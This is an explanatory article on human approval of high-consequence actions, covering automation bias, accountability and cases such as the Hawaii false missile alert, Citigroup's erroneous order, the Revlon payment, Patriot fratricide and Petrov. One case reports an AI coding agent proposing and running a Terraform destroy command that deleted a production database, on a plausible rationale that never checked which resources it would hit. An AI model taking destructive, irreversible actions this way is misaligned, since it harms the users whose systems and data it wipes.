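# Human approval of high-consequence actions: automation bias, liability and design in critical systems

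## What is a single-keystroke decision, and what is the human there to do?

Many critical systems hold an action back until a person, the approver, confirms it. For example, a bank employee confirms a large payment, or a pharmacist confirms a drug order. "Single-keystroke decision" is a loose name for this confirmation, which may take one key, a mouse click or a short typed word.

Terraform, a program engineers use to create and remove servers and databases, has a screen of this kind, which is reproduced in *Destroy infrastructure*, a page in the developer documentation of its maker, HashiCorp. The upper part lists what the program will delete, in this example a small web server and the software image it starts from. A summary line shows nothing to add, nothing to change and two items to destroy. Below it is a question about whether the user really wants to destroy all resources, followed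 by the words "There is no undo. Only 'yes' will be accepted to confirm." The user approves the deletion by typing those three letters and pressing Enter.

A high-leverage action takes little effort to trigger and has large consequences that are hard to reverse. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a command that removed the database, network and load balancers of a data engineering course site founded by Alexey Grigorev. The database held years of course data, according to Fortune (2026). Grigorev did recover, as he explains in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so "hard to reverse" is a matter of degree. The same command would hardly count as high-leverage if it deleted a practice web server, but it takes the same effort to type, so a person can't tell from typing it which case they are in.

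### Slips, mistakes and wrong recommendations

Psychologists distinguish a slip, in which a person intends the right action but hits the wrong key, from a mistake, in which the person hits the intended key because of a false belief. Both can leave identical traces. On January 13, 2018, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios in the state. Early reports described a slip, saying the officer had clicked the wrong item, but Engadget's *FCC: Officer behind Hawaii false missile alert thought it was real* (2018) reported that investigators had given a different account.

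James Wiley (2018), one of the investigators from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, reported their findings in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the telephone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal stated in writing that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. Because the officer refused an interview, Wiley would not rule out an accidental click. The FCC's final report, however, concluded that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real". *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser,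 quotes that passage.

How much a confirmation prompt could have helped depends on whether the officer's hand slipped or the officer believed a missile was on its way. The Hawaiian software did have a prompt: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" That question gives someone who has slipped a second chance, but someone who believes a missile is coming is sure, and clicks yes. The prompt offered little protection even against slips, because it had the same wording for tests and live alerts and did not show the text about to go out. An officer who had picked the wrong template from the menu would have learned nothing from it. Terraform's screen is better for both kinds of error. A stray key cannot spell "yes", and someone with a false belief can check it against the list of items, provided they read the list.

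In Grigorev's case, the human made a different mistake by accepting a wrong recommendation. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent (software that takes actions by itself) that writes and runs code for developers. The agent had been deleting files when it announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly than the alternative. "That looked logical," Grigorev writes, and he let it run, thinking it would delete only newly created duplicates. Fortune reports that a setup error on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

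Like the officer in Hawaii, he held a false belief, but in his case a machine had supplied both the proposal and the reason for it. The reason was good, but it did not establish which resources the command would affect. According to Rootly, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. A person who approves good advice without checking the evidence has shown the bias, though nobody will notice. A single accident cannot establish it, because the person may have examined the evidence and still agreed with bad advice, which is not automation bias. A careful colleague working without the agent might also have run the same command. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare people who receive a recommendation with people who face the same evidence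 without one.

Two kinds of error can result. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when a pharmacist dispenses ten times the right dose because the software recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the same pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. An approval screen can help only with commission errors, because it appears only when the automation has proposed or flagged something.

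Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been right. It concerns a person's attention over hours or months, while automation bias concerns their response to a particular piece of advice. The two overlap so much that some researchers would treat them as one phenomenon. A person doesn't have to be lazy to show either. If a machine is right 999 times in 1,000, a conscientious checker will find nothing wrong in 999 of those cases and will learn that checking seldom turns up an error.

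### Consent and veto

How much the approver can do depends on the system's level of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale that engineers still use. At level one the computer gives no help. At levels two to four it lays out the options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Above that it acts first and informs the person afterwards, until at level ten it acts without regard to the person.

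The step from five to six changes what happens when the approver does not respond, perhaps because they are away or reading another screen. A system that needs consent does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Requiring consent is therefore the safer default where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay, and acting unless vetoed is safer where delay is the greater danger, as in a reactor that has to shut down within seconds. Grigorev's account fits the veto pattern, since the agent stated its plan and he "didn't stop" it.

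Claude Code lets users switch between these arrangements from inside the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the screen in manual mode shows a proposed command, a short description and the question "Do you want to proceed?" A user can answer yes or no. They can also answer yes and tell the program not to ask again about commands of that form, so one keystroke approves an unknown number of later actions. On some prompts, a fourth option switches to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts proposed actions by risk) reviews them in the user's place.

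A single ladder of automation levels cannot describe a machine that does one part of a job alone and another part only with permission. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level. The approver at a typical screen has full control over execution but almost none over the earlier steps. The machine has already collected and weighed the evidence and picked the option, and the person sees what it selected for display. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They recommend that designers judge a level by its effect on the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill.

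Researchers dispute whether these models predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that results from constrained, artificial tasks often fail to match what happens in working plants. The levels are useful for describing who must act before something happens, but less useful for predicting how well that person will do it.

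### What Bainbridge argued

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the person may do the job badly. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, which almost always includes watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

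Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that a former expert who has spent a long time watching may be a beginner again, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the plant needs better than average control. Knowledge also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who controlled plants manually would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but someone summoned by an alarm has to decide without it.

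Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites N. H. Mackworth's 1950 report of vigilance studies as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So an alarm is needed to detect problems, and somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it.

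Bainbridge points out that an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are good. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, which she calls "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. If people are to check the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. The most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

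Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Unlike a plant operator, an approver responds to a prompt, so they don't have to monitor a quiet display for hours. But both have the same difficulty judging a machine that has more information than they do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, takes a more favourable view of the operator. It objects that the discipline treats variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, when few of its own remedies would work without people's capacity to adapt. An approver who departs from routine to make a telephone call is also varying their performance, and may be the only protection left.

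### How much a missed error costs

The value of an approver as a safeguard depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that they stop. Let *N* be the number of proposed actions in a period, *e* the share of them that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *L* the average loss from each wrong action that goes through. Then

Expected loss = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions a year and 0.1% of them, or ten, are wrong. An approver with a catch rate of 0.9 lets one through, and an approver with a catch rate of 0.2 lets eight through. If each error costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $50,000 with the first approver and $400,000 with the second. The lower catch rate is plausible, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a catch rate of 13.6% for paid testers in the company's own experiment.

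The records of the two offices would look nearly the same. A perfect approver approves 9,990 of the 10,000 proposals, and one who never looks approves all 10,000. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of either a high or a low catch rate, unless someone knows how many proposals were wrong.

The formula also shows how a more reliable machine can lead to more errors getting through. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate to 0.05%, so that only five proposals a year are wrong, but the approver, now used to a reliable system, drops from a catch rate of 0.9 to 0.2. Four errors a year then get through, up from one. At that catch rate, the machine would have to be more than eight times as reliable as it was originally for fewer errors to get through than before the upgrade. Whether real approvers relax this much is an empirical question; the arithmetic shows only the effect if they do.

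An average can mislead where one error would ruin the organisation. In that case, the chance that at least one error gets through matters more. If errors and catches are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*N*. With the original numbers, it is about 63% a year for the careful approver and over 99.9% for the careless one. Even a catch rate of 0.9 is therefore poor protection against a disaster that must never happen if there are 10,000 opportunities for it. The average also treats all errors alike. Someone who stops nine trivial errors but misses the one that deletes the database has a catch rate of 0.9. The formula leaves out the harm done by refusing good proposals. Someone who refuses everything catches every error but blocks all the useful work too.

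### What the approver answers for

Organisations keep a human approver for reasons beyond catching errors. Bainbridge noted that people keep some tasks because automating them costs too much, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. An approver also gives others somebody to question afterwards, regardless of how many errors the approver catches.

Responsibility, accountability and liability overlap in ordinary speech. A person is responsible for a harm if they caused it by acting or failing to act, with enough knowledge and control to make blame fair. A person is accountable if they must explain the outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it can fall on a company whose managers never saw the screen. In Hawaii the officer clicked yes, but Wiley told the FCC that the agency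 had no procedure to stop one person from sending a missile alert by mistake and required no second signature. An operator in that position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure of the wider system.

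## How do one person's entries cause large losses?

People also set off high-leverage actions that no machine recommended. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. In August 2020 Citibank, the group's American bank, meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 is a similar case, because the officer was acting on a colleague's telephone message, not on advice from the software. The causes therefore lie mostly in the entry screens, the warnings, the second approvals and the ways to cancel.

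### A number in the wrong box

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London trading company received a request to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader set out to offset part of the resulting risk by selling European shares. Two regulators later published detailed accounts of the next quarter of an hour: the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in British financial markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.

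A tool for working out how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had one box for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total.

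The trader checked the basket's size using a field that normally shows its value. The software calculates that value by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The outside data feed that supplied the price had failed, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and did not look at other fields on the same screen, which showed the true value. A blank field would have been safer because nobody could have mistaken it for confirmation. Trusting a computed figure in this way is close to automation bias, although the software had not recommended anything.

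At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks, controls that stop an action and that the operator cannot dismiss. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The box showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list would have meant going through about 40 screenfuls, but the software let the trader proceed without scrolling. One button cancelled everything, and another overrode all the soft blocks with a single click.

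The most relevant warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no value. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the desk's term for a basket's total value). One missing price had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up. Still, the threshold for this warning was $100 million, so a correct basket of $58 million would not have triggered it. A trader who had scrolled down and knew the threshold could have inferred that something was wrong.

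The last screen was a confirmation box. It accurately listed the 291 orders that the hard blocks had not removed, with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. A misleading display cannot explain this step. Perhaps the trader had already seen the expected figure once and was no longer checking the size.

The FCA traced what happened to the orders from there:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
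|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system accepted | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value. Most of the orders still passed, because the limit was $2 billion for each share order and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had also had a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. That limit would have cancelled the whole basket, but the firm didn't extend it to London until May 13, 2022, eleven days after the accident.

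The trading program's slowness did the most to limit the damage. The trader had selected an algorithm that sells an order in small slices over the day. In the nearly 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the value it had accepted. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

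Two teams were supposed to notice such an order while it was running. The desk that normally watched the firm's own trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order went out. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were meanwhile calling other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

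The trader found the error partly by luck. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had booked a trade correctly. They expected to see that the desk would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose. Instead, the system showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing fast. The trader went back to the order system, saw what had happened, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts.

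The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Reuters' *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* (2024) ranks the combined sum among the largest British fines for control failures since the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

The fines also covered failings that predated the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority's findings run from April 2018 to May 2022, a period in which it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed a value limit in one of their systems 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. One control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile,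 and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The regulator accepted that the trader's typing was the immediate cause, but held that the firm's controls should have stopped the basket.

### Three approvers with one misunderstanding

Citigroup's basket went out on the word of one trader. The Revlon payment needed three people, and all three approved it.

Citibank was the agent on Revlon's loans, so it passed the company's payments on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their old loans for new ones, and the bank had to pay out the interest due. As Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains, the bank's software, Flexcube, could handle the exchange only if staff entered it as though Revlon were paying off its loans in full. Staff then had to send the principal (the debt itself, without interest) to an internal holding account, called a wash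 account, so that only the interest left the bank. A correct entry therefore looked much like an instruction to repay the whole debt, and only a few boxes kept the principal from going out to the lenders.

One employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the lawsuit that followed, found that all three had misunderstood the same screen. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three boxes, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", as the bank's manual stated. The first employee filled in only the "principal" box, and all three employees believed this was enough.

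Flexcube showed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm, but neither included the amount. Some money was meant to leave the bank, so the staff expected the warning, and it gave them no reason to stop.

Staff discovered the error the next day, when the money was already in the lenders' accounts. To reverse a completed wire transfer, a bank has to ask the recipients to send the money back. According to Banking Dive, some asset managers returned about $385 million, but ten refused, and Citibank sued them for the remaining $504 million.

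The ten relied on New York's discharge-for-value rule, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a genuine debt, provided the creditor had no notice of the mistake. After a six-day trial, Furman decided for the lenders in February 2021, calling the transfers "final and complete transactions, not subject to revocation". The sums matched, to the cent, what Revlon owed, and he found that the lenders had honestly believed the company was repaying early. He thought it would have made little sense for them to suspect one of the world's most sophisticated banks of an unprecedented error of nearly a billion dollars.

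The federal appeals court in New York overturned the decision in September 2022. It held that the rule protects only a creditor who is entitled to payment when the money arrives, and most of the loans were not due until three years after Citibank's payment. It also held that the lenders had enough warning signs to make a reasonable investor ask questions, since Revlon was short of money and had given no notice that it would repay early. Citibank could therefore recover the $504 million, which it had spent two years trying to get back after its staff left two boxes empty. The lawsuit concerned only who kept the money, so neither court imposed a penalty on the bank or the three approvers.

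### An alert with no all-clear

The FCC concluded that Hawaii's warning officer had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The state held its own inquiry under Bruce Oliveira, a retired brigadier general. Oliveira's *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018) describes how the drill had brought the officer so close to a real alert.

During the drill, staff worked through a checklist and only pretended to carry out most of its steps, such as sounding the sirens, calling the counties and closing the steel doors of the operations centre. But they actually activated the alert software. They were supposed to choose an entry that sent a test message inside the agency, and the same menu contained the entry that sent a missile warning to the public.

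The agency had practised this successfully 26 times, but that record does not rule out a substantial risk. If each drill had independently carried a 10% chance of a false public alert, the chance of completing all 26 without one would still have been about 6%. The agency had replaced its alert software only in mid-December 2017, and many staff felt their training on it was inadequate.

Nobody was supervising the officer. Nicole McGinnis, a deputy bureau chief at the FCC, told a Senate committee that the night supervisor had mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor assumed the night shift would run it and was not in the room. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) argues that a required second signature would have prevented the alert, because the officer was the only one there who thought the threat was real.

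Much of the harm came after the agency knew of the mistake. According to Oliveira's timeline, the alert reached phones at 08:07. The warning centre confirmed to a caller in the same minute that it was false, and by 08:09 staff were telling the county authorities. At 08:12 a colleague told the officer to send a cancellation, but the officer sat without responding, so another colleague took over the mouse and sent it. The cancellation stopped the alert from going to more phones but sent no correction to people who had already received it.

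The checklist had no step for a false alert, and the software had no correction ready to send. At 08:13, an employee posted on a personal Facebook page that there was no threat. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records the agency's first official social media announcement at 08:20. Managers wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency before sending a correction to phones, and their first call did not get through. The correction went out at 08:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency's planners had already identified the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that having one ready would have avoided the delay.

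The agency dismissed the officer, and its administrator, Vern Miyagi, resigned. Oliveira reports that colleagues had been worried about the officer for more than ten years, and that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. These facts count against the agency as well as the officer, because its managers had documented the poor performance and still left the officer able to warn the whole state alone. Oliveira blamed insufficient management controls, poor software design and human factors. By the end of January the agency required two people to activate and verify both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

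### Shared weaknesses

In all three cases the wrong entry was valid and sat next to the right one. Fifty-eight million is a sensible number of dollars and an acceptable number of index units, so the software could have detected the error only by comparing the result with something else, such as the desk's usual trades. An employee at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo made a similar error in 2005 by swapping the price and quantity of a share order. Flexcube's "principal" box was worse in one respect, because its label implied that it alone controlled the principal.

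All three systems asked for confirmation, but their warnings left out important information. Flexcube's warning gave no amount, Hawaii's prompt did not identify the message, and the warning about Citigroup's basket could not state its value. A careful reader could have found 711 suspicious lines at Citigroup, but would have learned almost nothing from the other two prompts. Even an accurate figure is not always enough, as the trader's approval of $196 billion shows. These cases cannot establish how well warnings work in general, because regulators and courts investigate the entries that got through, and an employee who reads a pop-up and corrects a typing error leaves no public record.

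A second signature would probably have stopped the alert in Hawaii, because the other people there had heard the word "exercise". Two further approvals did not stop Citibank's mistaken payment, because the approvers looked at the same screen with the same false belief about how it worked. Suppose each of three approvers has a catch rate of 0.9. If their misses are independent, a wrong payment gets past all three once in a thousand times. If they all miss errors for the same reason, it gets past them about once in ten, and the second and third approvals add nothing. An organisation cannot tell these situations apart by counting signatures. The second approver needs a different source of information, such as the client's original instruction or a separate calculation of the amount.

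Cancelling was slow or incomplete in every case. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel, and Citibank needed an appeals court ruling to recover the money that the ten lenders had refused to return. AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security recommended that the government require message previews and cancelling features in alert software. Hawaii's software already had a cancelling feature, which could keep the alert from reaching more phones but could not send a correction to people who had already read it.

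## What has happened when operators judged a machine's recommendation?

At Citigroup, Citibank and the Hawaiian agency, the software carried out what people entered and made no recommendation. When a machine does make one, it can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it. As with the entry errors, the public record consists mostly of failures, so it cannot show how common each combination is.

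### Wrong output accepted

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On March 23 a missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

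According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary on the Tornado (2004), the first crew fired after the Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the aircrew noticing. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.

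The battery's crew had little information beyond the software's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture that other units had. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

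The crew made a commission error by accepting a wrong classification. It is less clear whether this was automation bias, because they did look for further evidence and the silence seemed to confirm the software's classification.

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 after its software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot. The same order would have been harmless in a mode that required human consent to fire.

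A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in the Iraq war and published a summary in 2005. It found that Patriot units worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. In that war, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

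Those numbers make even an accurate classifier hard to trust. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so roughly 30% of its alarms would be false. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than four to one. An operator who knew only that the software was right about 99.9% of flights would not know that most of its alarms were false.

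At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors judged a system's recommendations to deny claims without the time pressure of an emergency. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes the system, called PXDX, which compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two were not on the company's list of acceptable matches, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. The doctors could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

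Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple code-matching, not artificial intelligence, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. Reviewing claims after treatment limits the harm but does not remove it, because patients may have to pay the bill if Cigna denies their claims.

ProPublica took its figures from internal company documents. They are strong evidence that the doctors did not examine individual cases, because a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong, since a doctor can click through a correct denial as quickly as a wrong one. The number overturned on appeal would not show this either, because few patients appeal. Customers sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the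 judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The ruling did not determine how the doctors had worked, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

### Correct output overridden

Operators also do harm by disbelieving a machine. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper on an experiment with West Point cadets, the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected that identification. The paper gives the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement.

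The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. Aegis did not announce that the aircraft was an airliner. It recorded accurate data that fitted one, and the crew reported something different to the captain:

| | Data that Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the ship fired | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
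| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A code of the type civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The inquiry found that the military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, because an operator had left the equipment reading signals from the airport while the airliner flew on. It attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to crew members' unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. Someone in the control room called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting a surface battle.

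The display made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) describes another possible source of confusion. The ship first tracked the airliner under one track number, then switched to another, and the old number passed to a different aircraft. Anyone who asked for data under the old number would have received accurate figures for the wrong plane.

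Aegis held the right data, and the captain acted on wrong reports. Those facts are established, but the claim that the crew distrusted Aegis is an interpretation. They may never have noticed that its data contradicted them. If so, an arrow on the screen pointing up would have helped more than a lesson about trusting the machine more.

A Waymo robotaxi's correct response was overridden in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, with far milder consequences. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that video evidence shows the car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps the company's vehicles when their software's assessment is uncertain: "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

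The correct answer was yes. Preliminary findings from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, confirm that the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

The software had made no recommendation, so this was not automation bias. If anything, the roles were reversed, with the human assistant giving bad advice that the software followed. The car was stopped, which was safer, and it moved because of the assistant's one-word answer. Another car overtook the bus between the question and the reply, which may have led the assistant to think the road was clear, though this is not in the preliminary findings. The assistant's job also differed from that of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona,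 in 2018. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road throughout, while Waymo's assistant only had to answer a question about a scene more than a thousand miles away.

This error does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after a November 2025 software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo replied that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The available accounts do not show how many of the other violations a remote assistant contributed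 to.

### Wrong output rejected

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the best-known example of a person rightly disbelieving a machine. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites watching for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rockets.

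Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would not do it with five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and had gone into service with flaws. The ground radars, which worked independently, showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would take time to rise over the horizon. He put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

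His job was to report what the system showed, and people far above him would decide whether to retaliate. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. The false alarm and his decision to report it as one are well established, but much of the detail comes from his own recollections years later.

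Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a reason independent of the machine to doubt its output, because the warning did not match his idea of what a real attack would look like. The Vincennes crew also relied on their expectations, but they expected an attack and misread good data as a result. Petrov might also have been wrong. If the five missiles had been real, his country would have lost several minutes of warning because of his report, and people would now cite him as an officer who ignored his instruments.

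### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to his sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% were correct, and then authorised officers to adopt the lists. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

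If the account is accurate, the check would have caught the error when the machine marked a woman, but almost never when it marked the wrong man. With 37,000 names and a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army was describing what its rules required and Abraham's sources were describing what officers did.

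Kahn and colleagues write that the original account's claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect", citing December 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post. In their reading, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence human commanders required before a strike, under Israel's established rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote, say the controversy is outside their paper's scope, and give no other figure for the time operators spent.

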